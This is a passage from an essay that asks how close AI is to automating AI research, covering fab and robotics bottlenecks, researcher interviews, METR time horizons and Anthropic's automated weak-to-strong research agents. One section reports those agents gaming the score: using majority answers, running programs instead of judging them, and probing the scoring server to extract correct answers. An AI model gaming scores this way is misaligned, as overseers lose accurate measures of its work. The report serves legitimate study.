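The delays in the software loop come from experiments and training runs. A faster way of running a model can be in use within days, while a new training method may not be used until the next full-size model is trained, which can be months away. Chip design is also done largely on computers, and AI already contributes to it. Genewein and colleagues cite improvements that current systems have made to the circuits of production chips. But a design is of little use until a fab has made the chip. Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps over several months, and engineers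 then test the first chips and often have to correct the design. A new fab usually takes at least two years to build and equip, and its chips still need data centres and electricity.

Genewein and colleagues also estimate how fast the inputs to AI progress have been growing. The computing power that a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on AI hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. Together, these multiply to about 11 times a year, or roughly 1,400 times over three years. If chips stopped improving and nobody bought any more of them, algorithms alone would give a factor of 27 over the same period. That would still be rapid progress, but researchers may not be able to keep finding better algorithms with a fixed stock of chips.

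Physical labour therefore has a large effect on the pace of AI progress, but it seems much less of an obstacle to AI that directs its own research. People build fabs and data centres because companies pay them to, and they would probably carry on if a machine had written the research plan. Lee, who is sceptical about robots, thinks that AI could in theory run a whole society by having people wear cameras and take instructions through earpieces, though he hopes that people would refuse. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost.

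Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that could maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median guess is fifty. Self-sufficiency is a far more demanding milestone than directing research because machines would also have to do the mining, building and repairs. Someone could therefore agree entirely with Lee about self-sufficiency and still expect automated AI research soon.

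Some fab work that looks physical depends largely on knowledge. Lee asks how long it would take to restart the world's fabs if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks it might well take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan have unwritten knowledge, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. A robot with excellent hands would still lack that knowledge. Cotra replies that companies have a strong commercial reason to train AI on it, and that a system good at learning could consult the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. If Cotra is right, better cognition would solve part of the manufacturing problem too.

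### Why robotics would not speed up as much

A company with automated AI researchers would presumably set some of them to work on robots. Inference Magazine argues that they would not progress as quickly there as they did on AI, because ideas in robotics need different tests. A laboratory can test a new training method for language models entirely on computers, but a new method for teaching robots to fold shirts eventually has to be tested on real shirts. An arm that takes a minute over each attempt can make at most 1,440 attempts a day, regardless of how capable the researcher is. Google once tried to overcome this limit with an "arm farm", where robot arms practised around the clock, but later closed it.

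A realistic enough simulation would remove much of the disadvantage. Robots could then practise millions of times in software, and automated researchers could test their ideas about robots almost as easily as their ideas about language models. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, an online essay about which machines could replace human labour, points out that building better simulations mostly takes programming and physics. AI that is strong in these areas but weak in others could therefore help a great deal, well before it matches people in general.

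The main uncertainty is how much simulation can do. Inference Magazine suggests that large learned simulations could more plausibly help with planning and coarse movements than with fine control of the fingers. Hardware is even harder to test in simulation. Several groups are developing artificial skins that would give robots a better sense of touch. AI could suggest where to put the sensors, but simulation only imperfectly predicts how the material will hold up after a month of heavy use, so someone has to test it physically for that long.

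The robot's hands also limit what better software can do. An average man can lift 20 kg in each hand, according to an article quoted in Inference Magazine, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kg and a leading five-fingered robot hand only 4 kg.

Poor hardware can't be the whole explanation for what robots fail to do, because people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours. One reader argued in a reply to Inference Magazine that an AI system far more intelligent than people should learn at least as fast, which would immediately make existing robots much more useful, so worrying about robotics research misses the point. But human operators also have a lifetime of practice at seeing and moving, which an AI system could lack even if it surpassed every mathematician.

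Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and Cotra thinks they are not very useful mainly because their "brains" are bad. Lee puts more weight on the robots' bodies, especially their cost and upkeep. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying, even if it moves beautifully. Lee's favourite example is a sidewalk delivery robot, essentially a box on wheels, that seemed to work very well when he saw it six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he doubts missing technology is the reason.

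The two largely agree on what evidence would change their minds. Cotra wants to know how quickly robot hands are improving, and whether they are poor because nobody knows how to build better ones or because building them would be unprofitable. She also points to videos in which Google DeepMind's robots cope with small changes in their surroundings. If that technology did not improve over the next couple of years, she would expect robots to take longer to replace human labour.

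Lee will watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in their number would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if their hands were still clumsy, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. Otherwise, he expects cheaper, specialised robots to do 95% to 99% of a job and people to do the rest. In a data centre, people might still have to replace a failed part in a crowded rack without disturbing nearby cables.

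### When physical skill would become limiting

If AI systems directed research well and had already found most of the software improvements that existing chips allowed, further progress would depend on more and better chips, and therefore on how quickly people could build fabs, data centres and power stations. If a shortage of workers held up construction, physical skill would be the limiting input. It would become the limit more abruptly if people stopped doing the work, for example because they refused to work for a machine.

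Even then, labour might account for only part of the delay. In a hypothetical fab project lasting 36 months, 12 months might depend on how fast the builders work, while the other 24 go on permits, waiting for specialised machinery and adjusting it until it produces good chips. By Amdahl's law, infinitely fast robot builders would shorten the project to 24 months, a speed-up of 1.5 times. To do much better, robots would also have to speed up production of the machinery and the materials that go into it. Karnofsky suggests that AI might not have to automate the whole economy to produce explosive growth, and that better computers, solar panels, space probes and robots for mining and manufacturing might be enough. People or robots would still have to build all of these.

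## What do AI researchers say is the hard part?

AI researchers mostly talk about ideas, judgement and computing power when they explain what stands between present systems and automated research. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

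The sample was not random. The team invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. The team found them through papers on self-improving AI, conference workshops, recommendations and personal contacts, so most had probably already thought about automated research. A single author developed the categories from the transcripts, and the AI model Claude sorted the participants on some questions, such as how clear the path to automation looks. The counts give a fair idea of what these researchers were thinking about, but a difference of three or four people means little.

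### Having ideas and recognising good ones

Seventeen of the 25 researchers described roughly the same path, in which AI gets better at programming, takes over more of the work and eventually does research. One company researcher said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at AI research.

Fifteen researchers distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder. Many called the missing ability creativity or taste. Two thought the hard part was validation, because a model can easily produce many ideas but has trouble telling the good ones from the bad. A PhD student said this might be so hard because most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, but models tend to learn what is typical in their data. The student added that even experts with decades of experience struggle to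 pick the exceptions.

A company would need to make models more inventive if they lack creativity, but better at picking out good ideas if they lack judgement. A system that produced thousands of ordinary ideas could still do well if it recognised the best few before spending much computing power on them. One company researcher thought the threshold for self-improvement was whether a model could evaluate and rank its own answers, which models had only recently begun to do. The researcher expected human time to stop being a constraint once models could do this well enough.

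Eleven participants named computing power as a limit and five named data. Naming either doesn't rule out cognition as an obstacle, since one person could name several limits and the category covered anything that might slow or change the path to automated research. Some saw computing power as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more. Others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth, which concerns the pace of progress once AI is doing the research. One participant saw no limit except perhaps data, which they thought determines how far self-improvement can go.

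Field and colleagues do not list physical skill among the constraints. That is only weak evidence that research doesn't need it. The interviewers asked about work on frontier AI models, which people do at a computer, and none of the prepared questions mentioned bodies or robots. The team also formed its categories from ideas that came up in several interviews, so a single remark about robots might have gone uncounted. But the prepared questions did not mention computing power or data either, and participants raised those repeatedly. If researchers had been worried about AI's lack of physical skill, some would probably have said so.

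### What researchers expected in 2024

Owen had put similar questions to eight researchers a year earlier. All eight expected engineering, such as coding and debugging, to drive automation over the following five years, but disagreed about how quickly. Two expected agents that could write and run experiments from a plain description. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. Six of the eight doubted that AI would soon manage tasks like the sparse-attention swap or finding a difficult bug. Agents now do a great deal of this work, so those six were too cautious.

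The same researchers listed five weaknesses that AI would have to overcome, all of them cognitive: reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning, and novelty. One participant's example of novelty was a training method that works on very large models but had never worked on small ones, so nobody could have discovered it through small-scale experiments.

In Owen's interviews, six participants stressed the importance of planning and hypotheses, but their descriptions suggest that this work takes little time compared with writing and fixing code. AI could therefore save researchers most of their working hours and still be unable to plan research or come up with hypotheses, which they seem to find hardest to hand over.

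In March 2024 interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that every employee of an AI company had 30 digital copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much thinking. Most of the five said that the time needed to run experiments would become the main limit, and their guesses for the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times.

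The researchers disagreed about how much better choices of experiment could help. One thought that many people already choose well, and that noise in the results limits how much better they can get. Another suspected that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, so a company that picked more of them would gain a lot from the same chips. People who agree that taste in experiments is hard to automate may therefore still disagree about how much it matters.

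One of the five researchers did mention that physical testing is slow in robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors. But this researcher thought that building laboratories that give rapid physical feedback, the remedy, was more a task for other sciences than for AI research.

### Companies and universities

In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) reports that 21 of the 25 participants gave a clear answer on how AI would get to automated research. Twelve expected existing scaling trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers, while the other nine saw larger obstacles. Sceptics said AI needed a breakthrough in memory, creativity or taste, or in telling true hypotheses from false ones.

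Company researchers mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles, though there were exceptions. One professor expected AI to search through the design choices for a model, test them and keep improving on the results, and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. A PhD student doubted that language models could have ideas that change the direction of the field, because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do that. Yet the same student expected AI to find a much more efficient way to do the first stage of training within a year or two, so the two disagree less about the next few years than it first appears.

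Company researchers watch the work up close and see new models months before the public does, so academics often have to judge from older systems. One company researcher said that people inside the laboratories remember objections from two and four years earlier that turned out to be wrong. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, company leaders encourage them to discuss self-improvement, and the companies have investors to impress.

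Academics have no product to sell, and they remember decades of unfulfilled AI promises, but they also have incentives to be sceptical. A professor told Field and colleagues that academics who don't criticise seem not to know enough. One PhD student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared for their funding. The divide may also be partly regional. A professor in China said companies there were mainly interested in applications that make money.

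Company researchers are probably the better judges of what AI can do now, and progress in coding since the interviews has supported their views. Their experience is less helpful for predicting whether AI will produce rare, field-changing ideas. They have seen many engineering obstacles overcome and may expect the same here, but this obstacle could be of a different kind.

The company view has since become much more public. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". A request like this is less likely to be hype than a product announcement is, although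 claiming to be close can still impress investors. The signatories may also disagree about what remains to be done.

Some company researchers don't expect a clear moment when the last obstacle is overcome. One participant in the 2025 interviews objected to the idea that self-improvement isn't happening at all until one day somebody gets it to work. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic similarly calls recursive self-improvement in the broadest sense "a present phenomenon", quoted in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. That sense includes AI writing code for its successors while people still choose the direction, so his claim doesn't imply that AI can direct its own research.

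### How much of the work needs new ideas?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas but doubts that this will hold it back for long. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), he estimated a 60% or greater chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement.

Clark's argument depends on his view that most AI research needs very little inspiration. Occasionally someone has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The rest of the time, researchers take a working system, enlarge part of it, fix what breaks and scale it up again. They also run many variations on earlier experiments, and AI can help choose what to vary. Clark points to AI's rapid progress on the skills this work needs, including repairing software, reproducing published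 results and managing other agents. On one widely used test of software repair, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%.

So an uncreative AI could still improve itself, but more slowly than one that had new insights. If creativity also improves with scale, as Clark thinks it may, that difference in speed would shrink. In May he found only preliminary signs of creativity, mostly in mathematics and computer science, but the evidence from mathematics has since become much stronger.

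Clark's argument is weakest where he treats fixing problems as unglamorous engineering. Working out why a very large training run has gone wrong can also take judgement, so some of that engineering could require the research taste that other people say is missing.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open language model Tülu 3, thinks that people in AI overrate technical skill as a cause of progress. In *State of play of AI progress*, an April 2025 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he wrote that the main cause that year was probably intense competition between companies, and perhaps between countries. Researchers improve what their employers decide to compete on. When a new benchmark becomes a target, laboratories pay for training data that closely resembles it, and scores rise quickly without the models getting better at everything.

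Lambert describes research as much messier than a coding problem. Researchers poke around in the data, build up intuitions and start large runs because of a lingering feeling. While working on Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of artificial examples, meant to teach the model to follow instructions, also improved its mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find that they couldn't have reached by trying to raise a score.

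Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, from March 2026, develops the argument further. Lambert expects AI to automate engineering and basic model research, but he thinks three kinds of friction will keep progress closer to a straight line than an explosion:

- Agents do well at improving one number, while the best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many numbers at once.
- Extra agents bring less and less, because copies of similar models tend to suggest similar solutions. A researcher can keep three or four agents busy, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and he expects AI managers to run into the same problem.
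- People will go on competing inside companies over who gets the chips, and leaders are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth of them to an AI.

Lambert and Clark interpret results on PostTrainBench differently. The test measures how well an agent can train a small language model further to raise its score on a chosen benchmark. In April 2026 the best agents reached 25–28%, while versions that professional researchers had trained averaged 51%. Clark found this "already quite meaningful". Lambert expects scores on the test to become misleading because, he says, more than 90% of the difficulty in this stage of training comes from the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. If he is right, an agent could come close to the researchers' score and still be far from able to do their job.

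Part of Lambert's 2025 case is out of date. He took seriously the question of why models that had memorised so much had made no discoveries, but models have since made discoveries in mathematics. Competition is also distinct from research skill. It explains why companies try so hard, but a company would still need an AI with enough skill to take over its research.

He gives thinking a larger role in his later writing. In the 2026 essay he says that the final bottleneck will be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments. That November, Lambert (2026) quoted with approval the analyst Dylan Patel, who said that American makers of open models lack talent more than money. Patel's evidence was that Google DeepMind, Meta and the maker of Grok had outspent Chinese laboratories but still regularly fallen behind them. But Patel also thought that one Chinese company,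 Moonshot, was about as skilled as the leading American laboratories and was held back by a lack of computing power. His comparison therefore supports both talent and computing power as possible bottlenecks.

Lambert's first essay criticized *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. A reader who thinks an intelligence explosion is likely pointed out in reply that the scenario already allows for messy research. It assumes that people without AI help would need about five years to get from an AI that does all the coding to one that does all the research. If the coding AI made research five times as fast, this would take one year. The reader guessed three times as fast, which gives 20 months. If the gap were 15 years of work without AI help and the speed-up only 1.5 times, closing it would take ten years. Lambert's disagreement with the scenario is largely about the size of the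 gap and the speed-up, and nobody has measured either directly.

### Is a new way of learning needed?

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who helped found reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error, using rewards), thinks AI research is missing something more basic: systems that keep learning after they are released. He and his former student Khurram Javed explain their view in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview. Once a company releases a language model, the numbers that make up the model normally stay fixed. The model can use what is in the current conversation or in its notes, but it doesn't keep learning the way it did during training. Sutton finds it strange that anyone expects expertise from a system that has stopped learning.

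Javed calls this "absolutely an algorithmic gap". If a developer adjusts the whole model after each new example, the changes damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton believes this problem can be solved. He would give every number in the model its own rate of change, which the system also learns, so that most of the numbers barely move when a new example comes in. He would also keep adding random units during learning and let training keep the useful ones.

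They also say that current systems cannot learn how some part of the world works, using concepts they formed themselves, and then plan with that knowledge. Sutton does not think success at Go or mathematics counts against this, because in those fields the system already has the rules. AI research has no such rules for predicting how a large model will respond to a new training method, and a good researcher gradually develops a sense of it instead.

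In June 2026 Sutton argued that discovery takes three steps: producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. According to The Decoder, he thinks evaluation is the step pure generative AI lacks most. The two interviewees said something similar about validation. Sutton's criticism applies less well to agents that run experiments. Field describes a setup by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent changes some code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change, and starts again. That loop contains all three of Sutton's steps, but a person chose the score the agent tries to improve. Lambert made a similar point about designing benchmarks, writing that "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard."

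An artificial researcher might also manage without continual learning if it wrote down what it found and the company trained the next model on those notes. Javed accepts that the coding tool Cursor already does something similar by updating a model from many users' data at once, but he considers this inefficient and unsuited to teaching one system something specific. Nobody yet knows whether notes and regular retraining can replace the intuition a person builds over years of experiments.

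Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in the answer, because they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from experience. They were also speaking on an investor's podcast. If they are right, cognition is still the obstacle, since learning is part of cognition, but larger versions of today's models would not remove that obstacle. They hope to have a much better method of continual learning within a couple of years.

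## How well do AI systems do research whose results are easy to check?

AI systems now do very well at research tasks where a computer can score the result, such as making a program run faster or raising a model's accuracy on a fixed test. Someone else has chosen the problem and decided what counts as success, so an agent could excel at these tasks and still be unable to direct research. But the problems take a lot of thinking to solve, and the best models of late 2026 usually solve them at least as well as skilled people do.

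### How to work out a time horizon

The best-known measure of progress on such tasks is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes people, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

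Let *t* be the time a person needs for a task, *h* the model's time horizon, and *k* a number for how steeply the model's chances fall as tasks get longer. The curve is then:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If a model has a horizon of 4 hours and *k* is 1, it has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task. METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which for this model would be one hour.

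A 4-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, measured by how long they take people, not how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among 4-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

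METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. Longer time horizons are therefore some evidence that agents have got better at reasoning over long contexts, one of the weaknesses Owen's interviewees listed in 2024.

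### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour, and that figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, instead of a little over threefold. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

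In 2024, METR's RE-Bench gave experts and AI agents the same seven machine learning problems. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts were slightly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high at 32 hours. OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) had agents reproduce 20 recent machine learning papers from scratch. The best agent scored 21%, while PhD students working on a few of the papers reached 41% after 48 hours. People's main advantage then was that they kept making progress when they had more time, but that advantage has largely gone on METR's checkable tasks.

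Newer models also speed up the people who use them, at least on one task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure doesn't include any speed-up that Opus 4.6 gives over working without AI.

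The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

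Estimates are least certain for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. The new mix of tasks also made progress look faster, cutting the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported an estimate of 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. A month later, METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The November study added much longer tasks, but 27 hours is still a rough estimate.

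Some tenfold increases in AI time horizons are harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. So it was much easier to get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes progress since March 2025 more impressive, because all of it came after AI had passed the easier range.

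### Nine copies of Claude on an open problem

METR's tasks are mostly exercises written for testing. In April 2026 Anthropic tried its agents on an open research problem, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in detail in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The problem is how to train a strong model well when its only teacher is a weaker model. It matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are.

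In the main test, models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. A small model acted as the teacher and labelled the training examples, making plenty of mistakes. A larger model, the student, then learned from those labels. The team measured success by the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here *student* is the larger model's accuracy after learning from the weak teacher, *teacher* is the teacher's accuracy, and *ceiling* is the larger model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

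Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. In the example above, those scores would mean accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the computing power for training models.

Each agent had its own workspace and could send predictions to a server that returned a score. The agents shared findings on a forum and passed code to one another. Nobody gave them a plan, so they proposed ideas, ran experiments, studied the results and decided what to try next. If an idea depended on an untested assumption, they often tested the assumption in a small experiment first and went on to full training only if it held. When the team made them follow a fixed sequence of steps, they rushed into full runs and did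 worse.

They also succeeded with many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. One of the stranger methods checked whether each label agreed with the labels of similar examples, measuring similarity by the larger model's internal representations. It kept the half of the examples that did best on this and a few related checks, and reached a PGR of 0.75.

The comparison with the two researchers somewhat favors the agents. The researchers were tuning old methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The researchers also worked only about 112 hours, assuming eight-hour days, which is a seventh of the agents' total. But a laboratory can add agents at $22 an hour far more easily than it can hire experts.

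People also supplied some of the variety in the agents' ideas by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached almost three times the researchers' score. This supports Lambert's worry that copies of a model tend to suggest the same solutions, but it also suggests that a list of vague hints may be enough to fix much of the problem.

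Anthropic thinks that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. This is plausible here because the models were small and each training run took less than two hours. The approach would be much less practical for an idea that only works in full-size models, because few companies could afford many tests at that scale.

### How the agents gamed the score

Some agents raised the score without solving the problem, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. In a mathematics version of the task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In a coding version, the models had to judge whether programs were correct, and an agent ran the programs instead. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up.

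Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. When it closed one loophole, agents found others. Limiting how often agents could request a score helped only if the limit was extremely strict, at around ten requests over hundreds of hours of work.

The team used chat preferences for the main result because that task was harder to game. But agents could still submit as many attempts as they liked, which let them adjust their methods to the test data, so 0.97 probably overstates how good the best method is. Its results on other kinds of data are a better guide. After the team adjusted its settings but not the method itself, it reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice what the researchers' best method had reached on coding. The agents' second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. So the agents had made a real improvement, though how well it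 worked depended on the subject.

### Why the gain did not reach a commercial model

Anthropic then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using its normal training systems. The improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

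The method corrects the weak teacher's labels using knowledge already in the stronger student model. It measures how strongly the untrained student favours one reply over the other, estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example, and combines the two into a new label. If the teacher seems unreliable, the new label follows the student's preference. The student then trains on these labels, and the process repeats.

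On Anthropic's own data, the stronger model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had the model choose between A and B in a single step, and letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences. But they also think that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, and those features may be missing elsewhere.

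Human researchers' ideas often fail at larger scale too. But someone who wanted a method for commercial models would have worried about scale from the start, while the agents' score did not depend on whether their method worked at larger scale. The failure may have had as much to do with the goal people gave the agents as with how well the agents thought.

In a follow-up that August, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public tests for failures such as deception and flattery. For deception, the best method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large and beat ideas from experienced researchers. This is better evidence that such gains can carry over to larger models, although full-size models are often much more than 4.5 times as large as trial models.

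### Karpathy's overnight experiment

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, left an AI agent running overnight to repeatedly change and test a small language model. The agent trained the model for five minutes with each change, and kept the change if the model got better at predicting text it had not seen. By morning it had found better settings that Karpathy had missed, despite his long experience of tuning such models by hand. Some of these settings affected one another, so they are awkward for a person to adjust one at a time.

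In a longer run of about two days, the agent found around 20 improvements. Together they carried over to a model twice as deep as the one the agent had used, cutting the time needed to train it to a standard level of performance by about 11%. Karpathy did not consider any of them groundbreaking, but he had already worked hard to improve the code himself.

Karpathy expects this approach to work for almost any task where measuring success takes little computation. He finds models much weaker at softer tasks, such as grasping what a person had in mind or knowing when to ask a question. The usual explanation is how companies train them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, credits progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best when results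 can be checked automatically, as a choice of research direction cannot.

### What automatic scoring leaves out

The main criticism of these tests is that real research is much messier. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks METR's chart is nearly useless for judging whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He says the tasks are unrealistic and the human completion times METR used come from a small, biased group of people.

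METR itself had listed several ways its tasks differ from real work. A computer scores every task, which restricts the form of the answer and leaves less need for value judgements. None involves working with other agents or competing against them. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes heavily. The last two differences matter a lot in AI research, where one careless training run can waste weeks on expensive chips.

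In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus adds that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that software engineers often oversee projects lasting months or years. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in those companies' everyday work.

METR accepts much of this. It compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, because someone who already knew the project would be faster. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when their work is graded on overall quality as well as on automatic tests.

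On reliability, METR replies that 80% time horizons are shorter than 50% ones but have followed a very similar trend. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR also describes the people it timed as skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average. That is a reasonable response to doubts about their competence, but it does little to address Witkin's objection that there were too few of them.

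These criticisms are a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do any job that takes a person 27 hours. They are much weaker evidence that AI can't think well enough for research. Anthropic's agents formed hypotheses, designed tests that needed few resources, worked out why runs had failed and changed course, all of which is advanced cognition. AI now has these abilities to some degree, at least on problems with a clear score and quick feedback.

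People still did some of the most important thinking in that experiment. They chose the problem, built the datasets, decided that PGR was a good measure of success, and noticed when a high score came from cheating. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of safety research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

METR tested that ability in its November study by having models design new evaluations for AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Still, the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

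## Can AI systems choose and interpret experiments as well as experts?

On small problems with a clear score, the best models of late 2026 choose and interpret experiments at least as well as human experts and cost far less. Their ability to choose which problem deserves a team's time is much less certain, because the best test of research taste doesn't measure it.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares 20 models from 2023 to 2026 with human experts on research taste, meaning how well they choose experiments and interpret the results. Earlier tests had trouble isolating taste because they either mixed it with coding skill or had models rank existing papers, which doesn't involve deciding what to try. To separate taste from coding skill, Jaffe and Sherburn had another system write all the code.

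### Separating taste from coding

Each run has a Researcher, which is either the model under test or a human expert, and a Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8. The Researcher describes an experiment in words, and the Coder writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the numbers. The Researcher then decides what to try next. It can't run anything itself or see the code. The Coder must not suggest ideas or explain results. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder marks the experiment as failed and says what was missing. Two AI monitors enforce these rules, and nobody tells the Coder whether it is working for a person or a model.

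The eight tasks include choosing training data, training a language model from scratch, predicting human preferences and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that solutions don't end up in future models' training data, but they published one unused task. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The Coder then trains a small language model on the selection. The score depends on how well that model predicts good-quality text, and every language counts equally.

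The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu. An equal split would give each language about 55.5 million tokens, so the model would train on the same Zulu text between four and five times. A good Researcher would want to know whether this much repetition does harm, and how to filter out menus and spam without discarding too much text in a rare language.

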